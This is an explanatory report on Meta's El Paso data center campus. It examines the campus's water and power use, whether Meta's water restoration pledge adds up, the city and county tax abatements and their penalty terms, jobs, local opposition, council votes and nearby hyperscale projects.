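The first phase of the campus will use about 1.7 million megawatt-hours a year from El Paso Electric's main system. If fossil fuels provide 58% of that, as they did for the utility as a whole in 2024, fossil fuel plants will supply about 1 million megawatt-hours. Cooling those plants would take between 200 million and 800 million gallons of water a year, compared with 175 million for the whole campus. The figure could be lower, because turbines without a steam cycle need much less water and some of the power comes from outside El Paso. Most of the non-fossil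 power comes from a nuclear plant in Arizona, which uses treated wastewater from the Phoenix area for cooling.

El Paso Electric's current water use is hard to establish. Texas Standard put it at an average of 19 million gallons a day, citing El Paso Water's financial report. That would be about 18% of the city's water, but El Paso Water says all of its very large users together account for about 3%, or 3.2 million gallons a day. Texas Standard's figure would also mean that El Paso Electric uses about 1,200 gallons per megawatt-hour of fossil power, well above what even old steam plants normally need.

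But the 3% figure may be too low. The utility expects Meta to use 480,000 gallons a day and rank about 11th among its customers, so the ten larger customers would together use at least 4.8 million gallons a day. The figure could still be right if some of those customers belong to other rate classes.

Verónica Carbajal, an organizer of the local opposition, told Inside Climate News that she was concerned about water use at the McCloud plant too. The plant should add little to the campus's water use, because its engines reportedly run without water. A combined-cycle plant with evaporative cooling would have used about 350 million gallons a year to supply the second phase, twice the campus's expected use. The small engines therefore save water, but they burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant would.

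### The pledge to restore 200%

When Meta broke ground in October 2025, it promised to restore 200% of the water the campus consumes to "local watersheds". To do this, Meta pays for projects elsewhere in the area and counts the water each one is expected to save or supply, rather than pumping water back into the ground at the campus.

If the campus consumes the expected 175 million gallons a year, the pledge requires 350 million. In its June 2026 letter to the city council, Meta listed four projects:

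| Partners | What Meta is supporting | Credit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Arable | Sensors to help farmers time their irrigation, on up to 2,346 acres of cotton, alfalfa and corn | 105.1 million gallons |
| N-Drip and the Bonneville Environmental Foundation | Low-pressure drip irrigation for about 160 acres of pecan trees | 71.4 million gallons |
| DigDeep, El Paso County and El Paso Water | First running water for 28 homesites in Tierra de Oro | 0.97 million gallons |
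| DigDeep and the Lower Valley Water District | Running water for communities near the border | 0.43 million gallons |

The total is about 178 million gallons, roughly half of what Meta needs. If Meta used water at the average limit in its contract, the pledge would require almost 1.1 billion gallons, and these projects would cover 16% of that. Meta has time to add more projects before the campus opens. VirtualBX, a construction news service, also named the Frontera Land Alliance and Texan by Nature as partners, but neither is listed with the four projects in the letter.

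### How much of the credited water is new

Companies usually calculate these credits by estimating how much water people would use without a project and subtracting the amount they use with it. The result depends on whether the company counts withdrawals or consumption.

Suppose a farmer floods a field with 100 gallons. The crop uses 70, and 30 soak back into the aquifer. With better timing, the farmer applies only 80 gallons. The crop still uses 70, and 10 soak back. The farmer withdraws 20 fewer gallons, but the river and aquifer together lose 70 gallons in both cases, so the change adds no water to the region.

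This matters for the Arable project, which provides 59% of the credits. Meta describes the project's benefit as a reduction in withdrawals, while the pledge is to replace water that the campus consumes. Withdrawing one less gallon from a well does not necessarily make up for a gallon evaporated at the campus. Meta also expects the project's sensors to lower farmers' pumping costs and slow the buildup of salt in the aquifers. The sensors may reduce evaporation from wet soil as well.

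For the pecan project, Meta does claim a reduction in consumption, which is the right measure. It claims savings of about 16 inches of water a year across the orchards, compared with less than 2 inches for the Arable fields. Mature pecan trees in the region use around four feet a year, so the project would have to cut consumption by about a third. Drip irrigation keeps more of the soil dry, but the trees still need about as much water. Measurements from the orchards would show whether the estimate is realistic. If it is, this project alone would replace about 41% of the campus's expected consumption.

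The two DigDeep projects supply water to people who need it. According to Escobar's letter, 1,878 people in the county's colonias, low-income settlements that often lack basic services, still have no running water. But new taps do not return water to a river or aquifer, and the Tierra de Oro project will slightly increase demand on El Paso Water. The two projects make up less than 1% of the credits, so counting them hardly changes the total.

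### Whether the water reaches El Paso's supply

None of the projects sends saved water to the utility. The pecan orchards are in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and El Paso County, in the Rio Grande basin. Meta says pumping less groundwater there could improve the river's flow. If the wells draw on the Mesilla Bolson, the project could also help one of the aquifers El Paso uses. The campus sits above a different aquifer, the Hueco Bolson, and Meta has not shown how much of the credited water would stay there.

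A farmer who saves water may use it on another field, or an irrigation district may deliver it to someone else. The saved water would add to the river or the aquifer only if nobody used it. In years when the river is low, farmers have less river water to save, though pumping less from wells could then be more valuable.

Meta could have chosen a project inside the city's water system. At the Pure Water Center's cost per gallon, enough capacity to supply twice the campus's expected use would cost about $32 million. The city could have measured that project's output directly, but it has to rely on estimates for farm savings.

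El Paso Water could not hold Meta to the pledge under the service agreement. The utility says the restoration projects are separate from the agreement and that Meta selects, funds and manages them. Meta says outside reviewers verify the data in its annual reports on water use and restoration. Such a review can confirm the figures, but confirming a reduction in withdrawals would not show that consumption fell.

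Readers can check progress by comparing the volumes Meta reports for each project with those in the June letter. The acreage given for the Arable project is a maximum, and the savings would be smaller if it covered fewer acres. The credits run for 10 years, but Meta's leases could last 20, so the company would need to renew or replace the projects to keep the pledge going.

Oracle is also claiming water savings through Arable. The company expects to save 21 million gallons a year to make up for water use at its New Mexico campus (Lopez, 2026, *New initiative will save more water than Project Jupiter data center uses*). Nothing indicates that Oracle and Meta are counting the same fields, but ruling that out would require a list of the farms in each program.

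## Tax breaks, jobs and the local political response

In December 2023, the City of El Paso and El Paso County promised Wurldwide an 80% property tax cut for a data center costing at least $800 million. The city's terms now apply unchanged to a campus that will cost more than $10 billion. By June 2026, the city was opposing the campus's power plant before state regulators, and three of the eight council members wanted to start ending the tax deal.

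### The 2023 agreements

The city's tax relief lasts 25 years in two stages, though news reports often mention only 15 years. For the first 10 years, under the City of El Paso's *Tax Abatement Agreement*, Wurldwide pays 20% of the city tax on equipment and on the increase in the value of the land and buildings. For the next 15 years, under the separate economic development agreement, it pays the full tax and the city refunds 80%.

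The tax relief starts the year after Wurldwide reports that it has opened a building and spent $800 million. Until then it owes the full city tax, even on unfinished buildings. If it reports this in 2028, when the first computing capacity is due, it will pay the reduced tax from 2029 to 2038 and get refunds on its taxes for 2039 to 2053.

Each of the campus's five possible phases can get its own 25 years of tax relief. Both agreements expire in December 2058, so a phase has to qualify by 2032 to get the full 25 years. The relief also covers replacement servers, which a data center needs several times over that period.

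The county offered similar terms. Good Jobs First describes 80% relief from city and county taxes for 25 years per phase, worth an estimated $110 million in total, with about $73 million from the city and $36 million from the county. In February 2026 the county postponed a vote on amending its agreement while staff gathered more information, according to Hoodline's *El Paso County Slams Brakes on Meta's Massive Data Hub Deal* (2026). It is unclear what the amendment would have changed.

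The city also sold Wurldwide the land and waived most permit and development fees. El Paso Water had managed the site before the city took it over for industrial development. The city says the takeover happened before any talks with Meta. The refund agreement automatically covers any additional land Wurldwide buys within half a mile.

Wurldwide must rebuild about 1.4 miles of Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue as a four-lane road by December 2028. The city will repay up to half the cost, capped at $7.5 million, though the cap can rise to $9 million. Meta says it has invested more than $10 million in local roads, but that total may include money the city will repay.

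### What happens if Meta breaks the terms

The city can reduce or end the tax relief if Wurldwide misses certain targets, but it has few other remedies.

| Problem | What the city can do |
|---|---|
| No building open, or less than $800 million spent, within seven years of the first footings | End both agreements and recover any abated tax |
| Between 41 and 49 permanent jobs | Reduce that year's relief by 8 percentage points for each missing job |
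| 40 jobs or fewer | Give no relief that year |
| Road finished late | Remove a year of refunds from the first phase for each year of delay |
| Unpaid city taxes | Collect the taxes and end relief for that phase |

With 45 jobs, for example, the relief would fall from 80% to 40%. That is a strong incentive to keep at least 50 people employed, but Wurldwide has four years after the seven-year construction deadline to meet the jobs requirement. If the first footings went in around early 2026, the requirement would begin in about 2037, after up to eight years of tax relief.

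The right to recover abated tax is also weaker than it looks, because Wurldwide gets no relief until it reports meeting the spending and opening requirements. If it misses them, there should be little or nothing to recover.

The city can inspect the site only in years when Wurldwide files a report, and it must give 30 days' notice and send no more than two employees. Wurldwide can require those employees to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Wurldwide can leave either of its agreements with the city at any time for any reason, but the city cannot.

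### How much tax the city gives up

The table shows one year of city tax at different property values. It assumes a rate of $0.80 per $100 of value, a round figure close to the city's recent rates.

| Taxable value | Full city tax | Tax relief (80%) | Tax the city keeps (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $6.4 million | $5.1 million | $1.3 million |
| $4 billion | $32 million | $25.6 million | $6.4 million |
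| $10 billion | $80 million | $64 million | $16 million |
| $14 billion | $112 million | $89.6 million | $22.4 million |

The tax relief grows with the project because neither agreement limits the investment in a phase, and Meta does not have to create more jobs in return. The tax the city keeps grows at the same rate as the relief.

If an $800 million phase kept its full value for 25 years, the city would give up $128 million. The $73 million estimate is lower, probably because buildings and equipment lose value as they age. Scaling that estimate up to a $10 billion campus gives:

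$73 million × ($10 billion ÷ $800 million) = about $910 million

Adding the county's share brings the total to almost $1.4 billion. The city's published maximum of $550 million is five times the $110 million estimate for the first phase, so the city appears to have assumed five phases of about the minimum size. The $550 million figure is probably much too low for the campus Meta now plans.

The city's revenue forecast is also hard to check. The city expects to collect a net $83.4 million from each phase, which it equates to about $14 to $15 per household per year. But if $73 million is 80% of the property tax, the remaining 20% is only about $18 million. The other $65 million would have to come from another source, such as sales tax on construction materials, unless the two estimates assume different levels of investment.

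The tax relief is a loss to the city only if Meta would have built in El Paso without it, in which case the city is giving up 80% of a large tax bill. In the 2023 agreement, the city accepted that Wurldwide would not build there without the incentives. If that was true, the city is gaining the other 20% instead of nothing.

### How many jobs the campus will bring

| Jobs | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
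| Permanent, December 2023 | 50 | Required for full tax relief |
| Permanent, first announced | About 100 | Meta's expectation |
| Permanent, since March 2026 | More than 300 | Meta's expectation |
| Construction, early estimate | About 1,800 | Meta's expectation |
| Construction, at the peak | More than 4,000 | Meta's expectation |
| Construction workers on site, June 2026 | More than 2,300 | Meta's count |

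The number of permanent jobs rose to 300 with the larger campus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). ANI's *Meta, BlackRock $14B Texas Data Center Campus* (2026) gave the same figure in July. The tax relief depends on only 50 of those jobs, so Meta could cut the other 250 and keep all of the relief.

The 50 jobs must pay at least the median wage for the area, and the agreement sets a minimum of $16.43 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. Remote employees count toward the 50 if they live in El Paso County or within 50 miles of the site.

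The first phase's $110 million in tax relief works out to $2.2 million for each of its 50 jobs, or $88,000 per job per year over 25 years. For a $10 billion campus with 300 jobs, the figure would be about $183,000 per job per year. Job creation alone therefore can't justify the incentives, and the stronger economic argument for the campus is the tax it will still pay.

### The case for the project

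The city says the land produced no property tax while it was publicly owned. In April 2026, the City of El Paso (2026) projected that the campus would bring the city more than $400 million in tax revenue over 25 years, and other local taxing bodies more than $1 billion. According to Meta, those bodies include the Ysleta school district, the community college and the county hospital.

Local leaders also hoped the campus would bring a new industry to El Paso. When the council approved the deal, Jon Barela, head of the regional business group Borderplex Alliance, called Meta "a fantastic company" in a statement released by the City of El Paso (2023). County Judge Ricardo Samaniego, the county's top elected official, welcomed the project too.

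In June 2026 Meta said it was working with more than 130 local companies. One supplier, Faith Technologies, has invested about $80 million in El Paso to make equipment for projects including the campus. Meta says this investment will support more than 200 jobs, which could outlast the construction work if the factory finds other customers. Meta has also given $500,000 to local public schools and is paying for emergency help with water bills for 100 families, though these gifts are small compared with the tax relief.

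Meta says its payments to El Paso Electric will cover about $40 million a year in existing costs that other customers would otherwise pay, or about $87 a year for each of the utility's 460,000 customers. The savings are plausible at first if the campus uses plants and lines that El Paso Electric already has, but they could disappear once the utility builds more to supply the full gigawatt.

Meta also says it has an agreement with El Paso Electric that provides a financial backstop against stranded costs, but its letter to the council does not give the amount.

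### Who opposes it and what they want

The Sembrando Esperanza Coalition wants the city, the county and the utilities to end their contracts with Meta. It has repeatedly asked for assurances that data centers won't raise electricity rates, and it took part in El Paso Electric's rate case. In a handout quoted by Inside Climate News, the group said residents would be "subsidizing one of the richest companies in the world". *Proposed El Paso Electric Gas Plant* (Boulard, 2026) reports that the group opposed the data center over water, noise, pollution and utility bills in 2025, before the gas plant became an issue.

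The Amanecer People's Project has focused more on the power source. Its organizer Matthew Rodriguez said the campus's demand "wipes out all the progress" El Paso Electric had made on sustainability in five years. He also called the city's agreements "a bad deal" that benefited only Meta.

Many residents with no stated ties to either group also objected. On June 9, 2026, 183 people signed up to speak at a council meeting on whether to end the incentives, according to *El Paso residents, organizations seek to end Meta data center contract* (Ardila, 2026). Most of the speakers opposed the project, raising concerns about water, pollution, electricity and the size of the tax break. Public meetings attract people with strong views, so this is better evidence of organized opposition than of what most El Paso residents think.

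Representative Veronica Escobar wrote to Meta on March 25, 2026, to request public listening sessions and invite the company to a town hall with her and the local utilities, which had agreed to take part. The next day, Meta announced that it was increasing its investment to $10 billion.

It is unclear whether Meta replied to Escobar directly. In its June letter to the city council, Meta said it had met with elected officials, chambers of commerce, educators, nonprofit leaders and businesses since October 2025. Those meetings did not give ordinary residents a chance to question the company. The company also invited council members to tour one of its working data centers but did not offer a session open to the public.

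### Noise near the campus

The city's noise rules partly protect people living nearby. They limit noise to 70 to 75 decibels at the property line in industrial zones and to 50 decibels at night near homes. The campus is zoned commercial, so the limit at each edge of the site may depend on what is next to it.

The main sources will probably be the cooling fans and the McCloud plant's engines. At its expected average load, the plant will need the equivalent of about 440 engines at full power. Compared with one engine at the same distance, 440 equally loud engines add:

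10 × log₁₀(440) = about 26 decibels

If one engine measured 30 decibels at a house, about as loud as a whisper, all 440 together would measure about 56, which is above the nighttime limit near homes. This is not a forecast, because walls, mufflers and distance can reduce the noise a great deal. The best test would be to measure the noise on summer nights, when the fans will also be running hard.

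### How the council changed its position

Council member Chris Canales voted for the incentives in 2023. In January 2026 he doubted that most of the council would want to end them, given the tax revenue, but said he hoped members would take notice if Meta kept departing from its public commitments. In June he voted to start the process of ending the incentives.

Since the 2023 decision, the campus had grown far beyond its first phase, and El Paso Electric had proposed a gas plant after residents had heard about solar power. Mayor Renard Johnson said in April that the "vast majority" of council members had not taken part in that decision.

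Ending Meta's incentives was much riskier than opposing the power plant, and the council split over it. On May 26, members voted unanimously to stop recruiting or subsidizing future hyperscale data centers, the very large kind Meta is building, according to KVIA's *El Paso City Council unanimously backs policy against future hyperscale data centers* (2026). Two weeks later, they voted 5–3 to keep Meta's deal.

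Josh Acevedo and Lily Limón had proposed ending the deal, and Canales joined them. The five votes to keep it came from Art Fierro, Deanna Maldonado-Rocha, Ivan Niño, Cynthia Boyar Trejo and Alejandra Chávez (Que Onda Magazine, *El Paso City Council Keeps Meta Data Center Deal After Heated Debate*, 2026). *Meta says it will keep supporting projects in El Paso* (Gallegos, 2026) described the proposal as starting negotiations that could have led to cancellation, so a vote the other way would not have canceled the deal that day.

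Later that month the council considered negotiating a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer makes specific commitments to local people. The agreement would cover hiring, environmental protection and Meta's spending (Griego, 2026, *City Council to vote to begin negotiating Community Benefits Agreement*). It is unclear whether the negotiations went ahead. The city would have limited leverage because Meta already has its tax relief.

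### Why the city says it cannot cancel

Before the June vote, the city manager and city attorney said El Paso could not simply cancel its agreement with Meta. In the City of El Paso's *City Manager and City Attorney Statement on Meta Agreement* (2026), they said Meta had spent millions of dollars relying on binding contracts, and that a lawsuit could cost taxpayers millions without stopping construction.

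The last point is probably the strongest. Meta's company had already bought the land, and the site's zoning allows data centers. The water and electricity contracts are separate from the tax agreements. Even if the city had won completely, El Paso would most likely have ended up with the same campus, with the company paying full city tax.

In April, officials warned that the city's liability could exceed $1 billion. In *Potential legal impacts from breaking data center agreement*, Polk (2026) reports that the city's outside law firm, Husch Blackwell, gave a lower estimate at the June meeting: $370 million to $760 million in damages, plus repayment of the $8.5 million land price. The firm left out legal fees and some kinds of damages that it could not calculate.

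The lower estimate is close to five times the $73 million in city tax relief expected for one phase, so it may represent the relief Meta would lose. If so, the city's net loss would be smaller than the damages, because it would also collect the full tax. But a court could order payment long before the city had collected 25 years of taxes, and under the abatement agreement, the loser would pay the winner's legal fees.

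According to KVIA's *City of El Paso says it can’t ‘simply cancel’ agreement with Meta* (2026), Limón's office also raised governmental immunity, which gives Texas cities some protection from lawsuits. El Paso waived its immunity in the abatement agreement so that a court could order it to keep its promises, though Texas courts have generally held that only the legislature can waive a city's immunity. The city might have had a defense against paying damages, but relying on it would have been very risky.

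### New rules and the November election

In July 2026, after six community meetings and more than 2,300 public comments, the council approved a policy framework for future hyperscale data centers, according to the City of El Paso's *City Adopts Data Center Policy Framework to Strengthen Oversight* (2026). Developers would need a special permit, a public hearing and a final council vote. The framework also calls for stricter environmental standards and, where the law allows, commitments from parent companies. Those commitments would address one weakness of the 2023 deal, in which the city's contracts are with Wurldwide rather than its parent company.

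The council still has to pass ordinances to put most of the framework into effect. The framework does not reopen Meta's agreements, which may complicate the new rules. In the abatement agreement, the city promised not to add rules that target or adversely affect the data center industry. Wurldwide could argue that a special permit for data centers breaks that promise, but it would find it harder to show that a rule for future projects had harmed its own project.

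The council also allowed the city attorney to join utility cases more quickly. These cases often have short deadlines, according to the City of El Paso's *City Council Takes Action to Better Protect El Paso Ratepayers*. This change could affect Meta's campus sooner than the framework does, because El Paso Electric will need more approvals as the campus grows.

After the June vote, protesters urged residents to hold council members accountable in November. A resident filed notice of a recall petition against Trejo over her vote, according to KVIA's *Cynthia Trejo responds to District 4 recall petition*. Trejo responded that she considers the consequences for all residents before she votes.

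Four council seats were on the November 3 ballot, and three incumbents went to runoffs. Canales led his district with 34% to Matthew Guzman's 25% (Gallegos, 2026, *3 incumbent El Paso City Council candidates face runoff elections*). Canales had voted to start ending Meta's deal, so anger at the deal's supporters cannot explain why he fell short of a majority.

The other results do not clearly show how voters felt about the data center either. Salcido (2026), in *El Paso mantiene su inclinación demócrata; tres distritos municipales siguen en disputa*, reported wide leads for both Escobar, who had criticized Meta, and Samaniego, who had welcomed it. Voters had many other issues to consider, including taxes. The runoffs could still change the council's majority on data centers, but the same contracts would remain in place.

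### Project Jupiter and Fort Bliss

The council has little power over the other two giant data centers planned nearby, because Project Jupiter is in New Mexico and the Army's project would be on federal land at Fort Bliss.

| Project | Planned power | Power source | Main decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's campus | 1 gigawatt | McCloud and El Paso Electric's grid | City of El Paso for the tax deal, PUC for the gas plant |
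| Project Jupiter | 2.45 gigawatts | Fuel cells on the site | Doña Ana County and New Mexico |
| Fort Bliss | 3 gigawatts | Undecided, most likely gas turbines | US Army |

The three add up to 6.45 gigawatts, 2.8 times El Paso Electric's record demand. At a 90% load factor, they would use about 51 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly five times as much as the utility's existing customers use.

Most of that demand may never reach El Paso Electric's grid, because Project Jupiter will generate its own power and the Army has not decided whether its data center will connect. The effect on electricity bills could be much smaller than one would expect from the totals. The projects' effects on air and groundwater are harder to separate, because the projects would share the region's air and Fort Bliss relies on the same aquifer as the city.

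The Army wants the first 100 megawatts running by late 2027 and all three gigawatts by 2029, The Texas Tribune reported. The Carlyle Group, an investment firm, would pay for the project and use most of its capacity, but as of April 2026 it had no final agreement with the Army. Officials promised an environmental review before construction. The review will be especially useful if it counts the combined emissions and water use of all three projects.

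El Paso might also get less tax from Fort Bliss than from Meta. The land at Fort Bliss is exempt from local property tax, and whether the buildings are taxable could depend on who owns them. Project Jupiter will pay nothing to the city or El Paso County because it is in another state.

Project Jupiter drew similar complaints about too little public involvement. Doña Ana County commissioner Susanna Chaparro voted against it and asked for "more community engagement", KVIA reported. El Paso's framework could give residents an earlier say over the next hyperscale project inside the city, but they will have to raise concerns about these two projects with New Mexico officials and the Army.
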